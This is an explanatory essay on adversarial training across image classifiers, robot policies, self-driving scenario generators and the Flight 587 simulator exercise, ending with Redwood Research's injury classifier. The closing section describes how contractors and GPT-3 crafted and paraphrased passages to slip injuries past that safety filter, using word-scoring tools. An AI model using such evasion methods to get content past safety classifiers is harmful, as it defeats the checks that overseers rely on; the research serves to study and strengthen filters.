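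Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training still reduced accuracy by an order of magnitude more than it improved robustness. If this refers to percentage points, it is hard to reconcile with their gesture results, in which the ResNet50 lost 25 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 75 under attack. The claim makes more sense as a comparison between the total loss of accuracy and the small improvements from the newer techniques, which is how they put it elsewhere in the paper. Even then, a factor of ten looks too high for the laser task. Their practical advice, that a robot that rarely meets an attacker will probably do better with standard training, is easier to defend.

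### When the training helped

Adversarial training has sometimes improved ordinary performance. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they had few training images, especially for handwritten digits. A faint change to the pixels doesn't alter which digit somebody wrote, so learning to ignore such changes partly makes up for missing data. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. But having little data doesn't guarantee a benefit. The robot's gesture classifiers had only about 2,000 images, and they mostly got worse.

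The order of training may matter too. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) trained networks adversarially on a large image collection and then adapted them to new tasks. These networks did better than standard ones, particularly when the new task had few examples, probably because adversarial training favours features that people also use, such as clear shapes, and these remain useful in new tasks. The gesture experiments instead started with a standard network and added the attacks while adapting it to a small dataset.

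Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) improved one large network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They trained it on both ordinary and attacked images, but used separate batch normalization for each kind. This let the network learn from the attacked images without changing how it handled ordinary ones to suit them.

### Newer robot policies

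The trade-off is considerably smaller in recent robot studies, at least for the disturbances that the robots trained on. These studies use vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The models still need some protection. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), pixel changes of up to 8 steps reduced one model's success by 20 to 45 points on three simulated tasks.

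In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on worst-case changes to both images and movements, and had it concentrate on whichever kind of input disturbance did the most harm. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied patches that an attacker could print and place in a robot's view. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a robot arm to cope with coloured spotlights, using random changes to the images because they take less computation than worst-case ones.

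| Study and training | Ordinary success, before → after | Success when disturbed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: worst-case changes, 17 disturbances | 96.0% → 95.5% | 62.6% → 76.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues: patches, shorter tasks | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues: patches, longer tasks | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues: random changes including hue | 78.8% → 48.8% | 21.3% → 37.5% |
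| Watanabe and colleagues: same changes, hue fixed | 78.8% → 95.0% | 21.3% → 88.8% |

Watanabe and colleagues' results come from a physical arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, and the others come from simulation. Their two training methods differ only in whether the colours could change. When the program turned a red ball green but kept the instruction to pick up the red one, the right action no longer depended on colour, so the robot learned to ignore it. This had looked like a success in simulation, where the tasks rarely required telling otherwise identical objects apart by colour. The team discovered the problem by showing the robot grey images, on which it did as well as on coloured ones. Keeping the hue fixed made the right action depend on colour again. With a second robot model, though, the same fix raised success under ordinary conditions only from 47.5% to 51.3%,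 which could be chance.

Searching for harmful changes also seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues trained on randomly selected disturbances instead, average success under disturbance was 61.8%, slightly below that of the model trained without disturbances. On one physical robot arm task with 100 demonstrations, their full method succeeded in 95% of disturbed trials, compared with 65% for the standard model. Both succeeded in every trial without disturbances.

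The protection can be narrow. When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches specifically against the trained robot, its success rate on the longer tasks fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. With another robot model, training on patches raised the success rate on one set of tasks from 0% to 60.4% against the same kind of patch, but only to 2.8% against an attack that disrupts the model's attention. A different training method achieved more than 70% against both. On a physical arm, training against printed patches raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 48.5%, still well below the 68.0% the original robot achieved with no patch in view.

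## Self-driving cars: training on generated near-crashes

Developers of self-driving cars have detailed recordings of ordinary traffic, but these contain very few crashes.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier per mile than American drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026. Minor collisions and near-misses are more common than deaths, but a car that learns by trial and error needs many of them, including ones it causes itself. Nobody can let it cause them on a public road.

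A simulator can supply near-crashes. A common approach is to take a few seconds of recorded traffic, keep the road and most of the vehicles, and change the path of one nearby car so that it endangers the car being trained.

### Estimating how often a car would crash

Some early work used simulated crashes for measurement. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same driving system, which failed more often. They then tested the finished system in the situations the network predicted were dangerous. This took minutes to hours, while plain sampling took days. The method relies on the finished system failing in similar situations to the weaker ones. The driving tests used a racing simulator, so the estimated failure rate applied to that simulator's random situations, which did not model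 ordinary traffic.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly and colleagues trained simulated drivers to imitate recorded highway traffic. They then estimated the crash rate with importance sampling, which was 2 to 20 times as fast as plain sampling.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues reported a much larger gain, with testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. They taught the surrounding cars when to attack, training them only on the moments that mattered for safety. They also tested a real car on a track, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

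Both of these highway methods need the right probabilities for ordinary traffic. Suppose the model has drivers cutting in dangerously once per million miles, when they really do it once per 100,000. The estimated crash rate from cut-ins will then be ten times too low, however many simulations the tester runs.

Those probabilities are hard to get right. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain that popular simulators usually move the other cars by simple rules or replay recorded paths. The rules reproduce overall patterns such as traffic flow, but miss much of the variation between individual drivers. That is a serious gap for estimating crashes, since an unusually bad driver may be the one who causes them. Replayed cars can't react to anything the learning car does.

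### Generators that maximise collisions

Many researchers leave out the probability estimate when the aim is training. They use the same loop as in training on worst-case pixel changes, except that the generator alters another vehicle's path to make the car being trained crash.

A generator rewarded only for collisions can produce drivers who don't behave like people. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated cars that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to hit their target.

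A generator can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows a car in the next lane driving straight into the learning car's side. People sometimes drive like that, so making the attacking car drive more like a person doesn't solve this problem, and a bizarre attack may be easy to avoid.

Unavoidable crashes are poor training data because the car learns by comparing the results of different actions. If braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same crash and penalty, the car has no reason to prefer any of them. It may instead learn to drive so cautiously that it rarely enters traffic. For a similar reason, OpenAI made sure its agents could complete their workplace tasks safely.

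### SAGE: adjusting danger and realism

Nie and colleagues built a generator called SAGE that lets the user choose how dangerous its scenarios are. They began with a network trained to predict where vehicles will go next, and taught it preferences as follows:

1. The network proposes 32 paths for one car near the learning car.
2. A program checks which paths stay on the road and avoid the other vehicles. Any path that passes ranks above any that fails.
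3. The program scores the paths that pass. A collision with the learning car earns up to 10 points, with more for an earlier one, and a near-miss earns up to 1. Violent acceleration, very sharp turns and spinning lose points.
4. Training makes the better path in each pair more likely.

The team did this twice from the same starting network. One copy gave danger a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other did the reverse. SAGE then blends the two copies' parameters:

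$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the realistic copy and 0.6 in the dangerous one, λ = 0.25 gives 0.3. The user can change λ without more training.

Averaging the two copies' parameters probably works because both copies started from the same network and didn't move far from it. Averaging unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Nie and colleagues found that the blends scored about as well as a straight line between the two copies' scores would predict, and often better. At a given level of danger, blending parameters also produced more realistic driving than combining the copies' outputs.

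The first test of the generator, SAGE, used a car that replayed its recorded path and so couldn't get out of the way. SAGE caused a collision in 16% of scenes at the most realistic setting, 50% at the middle one and 76% at the most dangerous. A simple rule-based attacker caused one in every scene, and CAT, a widely used generator from 2023 that favours paths likely to cause a collision, caused one in 95%. But both had at least seven times SAGE's penalty for crossing lines they shouldn't.

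In SAGE, "realistic" means that the attacking car's movements are physically possible and look natural. SAGE doesn't estimate how often anyone would drive that way or check whether the learning car could escape.

The team then trained cars against each generator and tested them in 70 recorded scenes, first as recorded and then with SAGE attacking at full strength.

| Trained against | Crashes, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Average speed, ordinary | Crashes, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
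|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 23% | 72% | 9.0 | 44% | 62% |
| Rule-based attacker | 13% | 63% | 6.0 | 33% | 50% |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 7.2 | 37% | 58% |
| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 9.3 | 31% | 69% |

The car trained against the rule-based attacker had the fewest ordinary crashes, and a team that looked only at crashes would have chosen it. But it drove a third slower than the car trained without attacks and completed less of its route. CAT had a similar but milder effect. SAGE reduced crashes without these drawbacks.

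The SAGE car has an advantage in the attacked scenes because it trained on similar ones. When Nie and colleagues tested the cars on attacks from the other two generators, the car trained on a given generator's attacks crashed least against them. The SAGE car had the second-fewest crashes both times and completed more of its route than any other car. Its advantage may also come partly from the training schedule, which raised the share of scenes with an attack from 10% to 90% by halfway through training and gradually made the attacks more dangerous.

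### Leaving out crashes nobody could avoid

Mei and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SAGE, call a scenario solvable if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. They couldn't test every policy, so they used a single expert program that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route.

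They then trained the generator to prefer solvable attacks. The expert had failed on 606 of about 15,000 generated paths before this training, and failed on 20 afterwards. The cars came within about 0.58 seconds of a collision on average, both before and after the training.

The expert can wrongly accept or reject a scenario. Because it has information about the future, it may accept one that a driver with ordinary eyesight could never handle, such as a car appearing from behind a truck. It is also a fairly crude driver that brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but cannot swerve. It may therefore reject some scenarios that a skilled driver could escape by steering.

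| Training | Crashes, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crashes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT, including unsolvable attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, with more practice on hard scenes | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

Mei and colleagues' own results don't show that unsolvable scenarios severely degrade driving in normal traffic, though they write that this happens and cite later work by Feng and colleagues. The car trained on CAT's unfiltered attacks did better in ordinary traffic than the car trained without attacks. Filtering out the unsolvable attacks lowered the ordinary crash rate further, from 16.0% to 14.8%, but that difference amounts to about one of the 98 scenes tested and is smaller than the variation between training runs. The results are consistent with unsolvable cases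 wasting training time, since the car trained on solvable attacks needed 27% fewer steps to get its ordinary crash rate below 16%.

The larger improvement came from choosing which scenes to practise. A second network predicted the car's chance of success in each scene, and the program picked scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. The predictions were right about 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure, the car failed 88.5% of the time. Choosing scenes by a fixed difficulty score, or by the car's past results, left the ordinary crash rate at almost 15%.

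### Regret as a selection rule

Practising the hardest scenes is risky without the filter, because an impossible scene is always the hardest. Suppose a library has 960 solvable scenes and 40 impossible ones, and the car fails 10% of the solvable ones. If the program picks scenes in proportion to the chance of failure, the solvable scenes have a total weight of 960 × 0.1 = 96 and the impossible ones have 40 × 1 = 40. The car therefore spends 29% of its practice on scenes where it can't learn to succeed. Once it fails only 2% of the solvable scenes, that share rises to 68%.

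Regret avoids this. It is the gap between the best result anyone could achieve in a scenario and the result the system actually gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\phi)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi)-J(\pi_{\theta},\phi).$$

Here φ is the scenario, *J* is the score, π is any possible driving policy and π_θ is the current one. Regret is high when the current policy scores badly in a scenario where another policy would score well. It is zero in an easy scenario, where the current policy already gets the best possible score, and in one where every policy gets the same terrible score.

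If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the regret of a solvable scene is the car's chance of failing it. Filtering out unsolvable attacks and training on likely failures is therefore close to selecting scenes by regret, although Mei and colleagues don't describe it that way.

The two rules differ when a crash is unavoidable but could be made less severe. If the best possible driver would hit the other car at 20 km/h and the learning car hits it at 60, a solvability filter discards the scene, while a regret-based rule keeps it if the score accounts for impact speed. This matters for real crashes, where drivers often brake to reduce the severity of a collision they can't avoid.

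Finding the best achievable result is the difficult part. Dennis and colleagues estimated it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) by training a second learner. Their generator earned reward when the second learner did well in a scenario and the first did badly, so it gained nothing from impossible scenarios. But if both learners fail in a scenario that a better one could handle, the method wrongly treats it as impossible.

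Regret also doesn't measure likelihood. Solvable encounters with an elephant and with a cyclist could have the same regret. To estimate how much harm practice could prevent, a developer would have to measure regret in units of harm and multiply it by how often the scenario occurs.

### Three ways of judging realism

SCENGE, Adv-BMT and RCG are three generators from 2025, and each uses a different test of realism.

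*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes SCENGE, a method in which a language model generates a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, based on traffic rules, driving-test questions and a list of common situations that lead to crashes. A second program then moves some of the surrounding cars to block the learning car's view and its escape routes. Moving four cars caused more collisions than moving two, but moving six caused fewer than either, perhaps because the learning car drove more cautiously in such chaotic traffic.

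Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of the scenarios and rated their plausibility at an average of 4.8 out of 5. This suggests that the scenes look believable, but Liu and colleagues don't report ratings for ordinary traffic or for other generators' scenes, so the 4.8 is hard to interpret. The ratings also don't measure how often such scenes occur.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the moment of the crash, including the angle and speed of the attacking car. A network trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then reconstructs how that car got there. The program rejects cars that hardly move before the crash and cars that turn too sharply.

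This makes it easy to produce many kinds of crash from one recording. When the attacker had to be a car already in the scene, Adv-BMT's attackers hit a car following its recorded path every time, compared with 47% to 58% of the time for three earlier generators. They also hit other vehicles in 39% of cases, more often than the earlier generators' attackers. The team judged realism partly by comparing speeds and accelerations with those in recorded traffic, and one of the earlier generators, STRIVE, did slightly better on both. This comparison is a weak test of realism, since a driver can cause a severe crash at a normal speed.

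*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the attacker's behaviour with that of road users in real crashes. The team started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and removed those in which the view was poor, the collision was unavoidable or too little happened beforehand. That left 144 accidents involving 385 road users. The team used software to estimate each road user's path and labelled the behaviour by whether it had made the situation safer or more dangerous. They used these examples to refine a network trained on ordinary traffic, so that it placed similar behaviour close together. For each new scene, RCG takes the six proposed paths that come closest to the learning car and picks the one most like known unsafe behaviour.

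This test comes closer to measuring likelihood than the other two, because it favours dangerous things that people actually do. It still doesn't estimate how often people do them, and 144 accidents can't cover all the ways people crash.

| Generator | Main evidence of realism | Result of training in simulation | Test of the trained car outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCENGE | Ratings by licensed drivers | Crashes on unseen routes: 3.1%, against 4.3% with the next best generator | Recorded street images |
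| Adv-BMT | Speeds and accelerations, plus limits on waiting and turning | Ordinary crashes: 11%, against 14% without attacks | None |
| RCG, added to CAT | Similarity to unsafe behaviour, including in real crashes | Ordinary success: 52.2%, against 50.5% with CAT alone | None |

Only SCENGE's training was tested on real data. The team picked 2,700 images of potentially risky moments from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and compared each network's path with the human driver's. Training on SCENGE's scenarios brought the network's path 21.7% closer to the human's. This is encouraging, but the network wasn't controlling a car, and a path closer to the human's isn't necessarily safer.

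Liu and colleagues also staged two of SCENGE's scenarios on a closed road with a different, commercial self-driving vehicle. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter while turning left in 9 of 15. Like GPT-Red's attack on the real vending machine, these runs confirmed a weakness without testing a fix.

RCG's results also suggest that the most dangerous scenarios aren't always the best to train on. Cars succeeded in 39% of the scenes from CAT with RCG's selection, compared with 32% of those from CAT alone, so RCG made the attacks milder. Yet cars that trained on the milder attacks succeeded more often in all seven kinds of test, including CAT's original attacks. The milder attacks may have worked better because they were more realistic, or because they were easier to learn from.

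### The effect on ordinary driving

Several teams used CAT as a baseline, and they trained cars in the same simulator, MetaDrive, on scenes from the same collection of Waymo recordings. This makes CAT a useful check on all these results. If attacks that maximise collisions reliably made ordinary driving worse, CAT should have done so in every team's tests.

| Study | Ordinary crashes: no attacks → CAT | Ordinary route completion: no attacks → CAT |
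|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 23% → 18% | 72% → 67% |
| Mei and colleagues | 18.7% → 16.0% | 73.7% → 75.7% |
| Adv-BMT | 14% → 14% | 72% → 71% |

The effect on route completion varies in direction across studies. The studies used different numbers of scenes and different training settings, and the results varied a lot between runs, so no single study is enough to conclude that such training helps or harms ordinary driving in general.

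Stoler and colleagues found that training with CAT barely changed the success rate in ordinary driving, from 49.8% to 50.5%. Across all their tests, CAT cut crashes from 39.0% to 28.5% but raised the share of drives that ended off the road from 24.9% to 34.7%, largely replacing one kind of failure with another. In the team's examples, a car trained with another generator, SEAL, overreacts to a merging vehicle and hits a third one, or turns too wide and leaves the road. RCG hardly changed the crash rate, and most of its benefit came from reducing off-road exits.

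Training against GOOSE, a generator that also learns by trial and error, seems to have done more harm. The success rate in ordinary driving fell from 49.8% to 43.5%, although this result also varied widely between runs.

A more basic limitation is that these cars drive very badly. The best crash rates in these MetaDrive studies are around 10% in ordinary scenes. Mei and colleagues' scenes last nine seconds, so a car with that crash rate would crash about every minute and a half. The cars learned from a few hundred scenes, so almost any relevant practice might help them. A commercial system already handles nearly all such scenes, and its remaining failures may be quite different. A drop in crash rate from 16% to 12% in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the same training would make a commercial car safer.

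### Waymo's tornadoes and elephants

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the sensor data its cars would record in situations they have never encountered. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to produce interactive 3D environments. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images.

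Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other road users, or change what the Waymo car does. The last option lets them replay a real drive and check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo considers simulations made this way the most realistic because they start from real events.

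The scenes in the announcement include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Others are much more likely, such as a car driving the wrong way or one carrying badly secured furniture.

The scenes look convincing to a person, but it is hard to check whether they match what the car's sensors would record. Waymo could compare a simulated cyclist with thousands of recorded ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of an elephant on a city street. It is also unclear what a taxi should do near a tornado, and Waymo doesn't explain in the announcement how it decides whether the car did well.

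Including the elephant is still reasonable, because a car that has learned to slow down and keep its distance from a large, unfamiliar animal may do the same for an escaped horse. The Texas longhorn in another scene is a more likely version of the same problem. Whether the training carries over to more common animals would be worth testing, for instance by training one version of the system with exotic animals and one without, then comparing them on recordings of horses and cattle.

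Waymo's announcement doesn't compare crash rates with and without the generated scenes, or say how much of the system's training uses them. It says that the company's cars have driven billions of miles in simulation and that the new model creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, so the scenes may matter more for testing than for training.

Some of the failures that led Waymo to recall its software were far less exotic. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, because the software mispredicted how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. In May 2024, a car hit a utility pole. Waymo recalled its software again in 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains, and again that December because they had driven past stopped school buses.

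The towed truck is closest to the scenes in the announcement, which include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. A generator could help with rare arrangements like this. School buses stop every school day, and driving past a stopped one could kill a child, so that scenario is both severe and likely. Waymo's engineers could presumably create it with the World Model's layout controls, but they would first have to think of it.

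## Pilots: the exaggerated simulator exercise before American Airlines Flight 587

Airlines use simulators to train pilots for emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air. In the late 1990s, one American Airlines exercise simulated turbulence from another aircraft rolling a large jet onto its side. On 12 November 2001, a pilot who had practised this exercise met mild turbulence in a real jet and reacted so strongly that the tail fin broke off. Training on worst-case pixel changes often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the exercise may similarly have made this pilot worse at handling ordinary turbulence.

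### Seven seconds on Flight 587

Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York for Santo Domingo about 1 minute 40 seconds after a Boeing 747. Aircraft leave behind them swirling air called wake turbulence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what followed in its report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). Flight 587 crossed the 747's wake twice. The second time, it was flying at about 240 knots and was already banked 23° in a left turn. The wake would have rolled it about another 10°, which a modest turn of the control wheel could have corrected.

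The first officer, who was flying, turned the wheel most of the way to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. The rudder is a hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the aircraft's nose left or right. In about seven seconds, he moved the rudder as far as it would go to the right, left, right, left and right again. These reversals made the aircraft slide further sideways, until the force on the fin was about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground.

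The NTSB concluded that the first officer's pedal movements alone caused the dangerous sideways motion. If he had stopped at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft would have straightened out by itself.

He probably didn't realise this, because the rudder is a confusing way to control roll. Pilots normally roll an aircraft with the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings. The rudder first swings the nose, which makes the aircraft slide sideways, and the sideways airflow then rolls it. The aircraft can therefore keep rolling to the right after the pilot presses the left pedal. A pilot who blames the wake for that roll may press harder and make it worse. The captain also seems to have blamed the wake, and told the first officer to hang on.

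### Why the airline taught upset recovery

American had a good reason to offer the training. A review of large-aircraft accidents from 1987 to 1996 found that loss of control was the leading cause, and airline pilots generally had no practice in recovering from an upset, such as an unintended bank of more than 45°. American began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996. Pilots received 6.5 hours of initial classroom teaching and then practiced in a simulator. The first officer attended the class in March 1997 and had four simulator sessions between November 1997 and December 2000.

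The course booklet described the rudder as the most effective way to control roll when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. In a video of the class, the instructor recommended small, smooth rudder movements and warned against jamming the pedal down.

Several experts objected to the emphasis on the rudder. In May 1997, one of American's managers wrote that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach pilots to use the rudder as their main roll control in those conditions. He thought the simulator was very likely to give them false confidence. In August, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, called the course excellent but shared the concern about the rudder. American's chief pilot replied that the course didn't advocate using the rudder first or by itself. The airline edited the booklet and added a warning to the video.

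### The exercise, step by step

One simulator exercise taught pilots to recover from an extreme bank:

1. The instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, sometimes specifically a 747, and gave the usual wake warnings.
2. The simulator produced light turbulence during the climb.
3. The instructor pressed a button. The aircraft rolled about 10° one way, then rolled hard the other way.
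4. The simulator suppressed the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50° or 10 seconds had passed. It then restored them over 1.3 seconds, while the aircraft's momentum was meant to carry it past 90°.
5. The pilot levelled the wings.

Nobody told the pilots that their simulator controls would stop working. Instructors told them to react quickly, and at least two of the three who had taught the first officer recommended using some rudder.

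| | In the exercise | In a real A300-600 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank after meeting a wake | Past 90° | Usually 30° or less in pilots' reports, and never more than 60° |
| Control inputs at the start of the roll | Suppressed | Effective |
| Furthest the rudder pedal moves at 240 knots | 10° to 19° in tests | 7.9° |
| Sideways force from heavy rudder use | Missing | Strong |

Only a few pilots' reports involved large aircraft, and pilots tend to overestimate how far they rolled, so the real angles were probably smaller than reported. The NTSB knew of no accident in which a wake had made a heavy airliner lose control.

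The exercise was more plausible for the smaller, short-winged jets that made up more than half of American's fleet at the time, because a wake might roll them much further. The airline's A300 pilots practised with the same scenario, although the manager responsible for A300 training standards testified that the airline never thought a normal wake could upset its larger aircraft.

The scenario therefore resembled real flying, with a familiar cockpit and warnings, but was extremely unlikely to happen in an A300. Its feasibility was mixed, because pilots could do little at first but could eventually recover.

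After the crash, investigators had six pilots repeat the exercise. On their first attempt, all six turned the wheel fully and used some rudder, and three kept the bank below 90°. They then tried four prescribed responses, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for every response.

The exercise thus gave pilots little reason to prefer a gentle response. It was partly like an unavoidable crash in a driving simulator, where every action leads to a similar result. It also hid the main danger of heavy rudder use, because the simulator did not represent the growing strain on the fin. In *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the NTSB, Ivey listed the missing sideways forces among the exercise's deficiencies.

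### What the first officer may have learned

The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused the first officer to have an unrealistic and exaggerated view" of wake turbulence. It could also have led him to associate wakes with aggressive recovery and to develop responses that would have a very different and confusing effect in flight.

The order of events on Flight 587 fits this explanation. In the exercise, the aircraft rolled slightly one way just before rolling violently the other way. On the real flight, the wake pushed the aircraft slightly left, and the first officer's own response then rolled it sharply right. If he expected a second roll because of the exercise, he could easily have mistaken the effect of his controls for the wake and pressed the left pedal to counter it.

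The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, defines negative training as training that leaves people performing worse in real operations than they would have without it. Showing that the exercise met this definition would require knowing what the first officer would have done without the course, so "could have" is the right wording.

### The other causes

There were at least three other explanations for the first officer's response, and they probably worked together.

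The first officer had overreacted to wakes before. A captain remembered him making rapid, full rudder reversals in a Boeing 727 in 1997, after a wake that seemed to need only a small correction. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that American's course had taught him to do this. That is evidence against the course, but not necessarily against the simulator exercise, because his first simulator session wasn't until November 1997 and he may have picked up the habit in the classroom.

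The A300-600's rudder was also unusually sensitive. Its pedals needed the least force of any airliner the NTSB compared, and the same pedal movement had twice the effect at 250 knots as at 165. At 240 knots, the pedal reached its limit after about 30% of the distance it travelled in the check on the ground. The first officer used the rudder's full range, but he may have meant to use only part of it.

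Before the crash, American also didn't teach its pilots that the pedals' range shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. According to one of its managers, most of them believed that full rudder reversals couldn't damage an aircraft flying below its design manoeuvring speed. Flight 587 was below that speed, but the certification rules covered a single full rudder movement and did not require the fin to survive repeated reversals.

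The board's five members agreed that the first officer's pedal movements caused the crash and that the rudder design and the training both contributed. They disagreed about which contributing factor to list first. Their staff had put the training first, but the majority reversed the order, arguing that the design needed more attention because the board had to look to the future. Carol Carmody and Richard Healing voted against the change. Carmody pointed out that the rudder system had not been an issue in about 16 million hours of testing and operation until a pilot from this course flew it. She also said the staff had found no example of unusual rudder use by the first officer before the course.

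Her second point is stronger than her first. Pilots rarely use the rudder at high speed except after an engine failure, so even millions of uneventful flight hours provide little evidence about how the system behaves when pilots use the rudder at those speeds.

American rejected the criticism of its training, saying that studies done for the NTSB showed the course was irrelevant to the crash (Learmount and Warwick, *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident*). It also accused Airbus of withholding vital safety data (AIN, *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings*, 2007). Airbus denied this and said it had told American several times that its training was wrong. Each company had an obvious interest in blaming the other.

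### How much one crash can show

The crash is good evidence that a strong reaction to a mild wake can destroy an airliner, and investigators found a believable way that an unrealistic exercise could have encouraged that reaction. But the crash doesn't show how often the exercise had this effect. Many other pilots took the course without crashing, and this pilot's earlier habits make it hard to tell what the simulator taught him.

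Pilots were also using the rudder this way before the course existed. In a 1995 study of 33 upsets, most of them caused by wakes, pilots used the rudder in 11. In another case, a pilot applied full rudder and wheel after a wake rolled a Boeing 737 by about 25°. He recovered and credited his training in unusual attitudes.

American could have taught recovery from a 90° bank without telling A300 pilots that a wake had caused it and without secretly disabling their controls. That is a narrower criticism than saying upset training did more harm than good overall, which the crash does not show. Showing it would require comparing pilots with and without the training across many kinds of upset, including those in which a fast, forceful response is right.

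### Changing the training

American later made both changes. The instructor now puts the simulated aircraft into an unusual position, freezes it, and discusses the situation with the pilot, who then takes over and recovers. The instructor no longer describes the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. The airline also began teaching pilots about the rudder's limits and telling them to use only a little rudder, if any, when recovering from a roll.

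The NTSB found similar shortcomings at other airlines, but still wanted the FAA to make upset training compulsory, as it had recommended in 1996. It also asked for guidance on avoiding negative training and suggested, among other things, using simpler equipment for some lessons, such as a simulator without motion or a computer screen. Pilots can learn false lessons from a convincing simulator about forces it reproduces badly, and they are less likely to mistake a diagram on a screen for the feel of an aircraft.

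Making the training compulsory took much longer. In 2010, after a different airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, Congress ordered the FAA to require it. The FAA issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to start the simulator training.

In 2016 the FAA also set standards for simulators used in this training. Instructors must be able to see how the pilot is using the controls and when the simulated aircraft has gone beyond the range in which its behaviour is known to be accurate. The standards generally rule out creating an upset by weakening the controls while the pilot is flying, as American's exercise did.

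Accident rates are a poor measure of whether these changes worked, because fatal losses of control are very rare at U.S. airlines and many other things changed over the same period. A more useful test would surprise pilots with an upset in a specially equipped aircraft and compare those trained in different ways. It should include some mild wakes, to check whether pilots have also learned when to do very little.

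## Filters for harmful text: the injury classifier and its successors

Researchers can retrain and retest a text filter as often as they like, but they can't rerun Flight 587 with a differently trained pilot. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to build a filter that would never let through a sentence in which someone gets hurt. The injuries were fictional and stood in for the catastrophes a future AI system might cause. The filter fell well short of that goal, and some of the likely reasons matter for the filters AI companies use now.

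### A filter for fictional injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, which meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

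People can usually recognise an injury in a story, but no simple program can. The team wanted a task with this property because real catastrophes are also hard to define in code.

They started with about 166,000 labelled examples, a tenth of which contained injuries. They then added adversarial examples in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got a score below 5% from the classifier. This produced 1,492 training examples.
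2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score, and the other suggested replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

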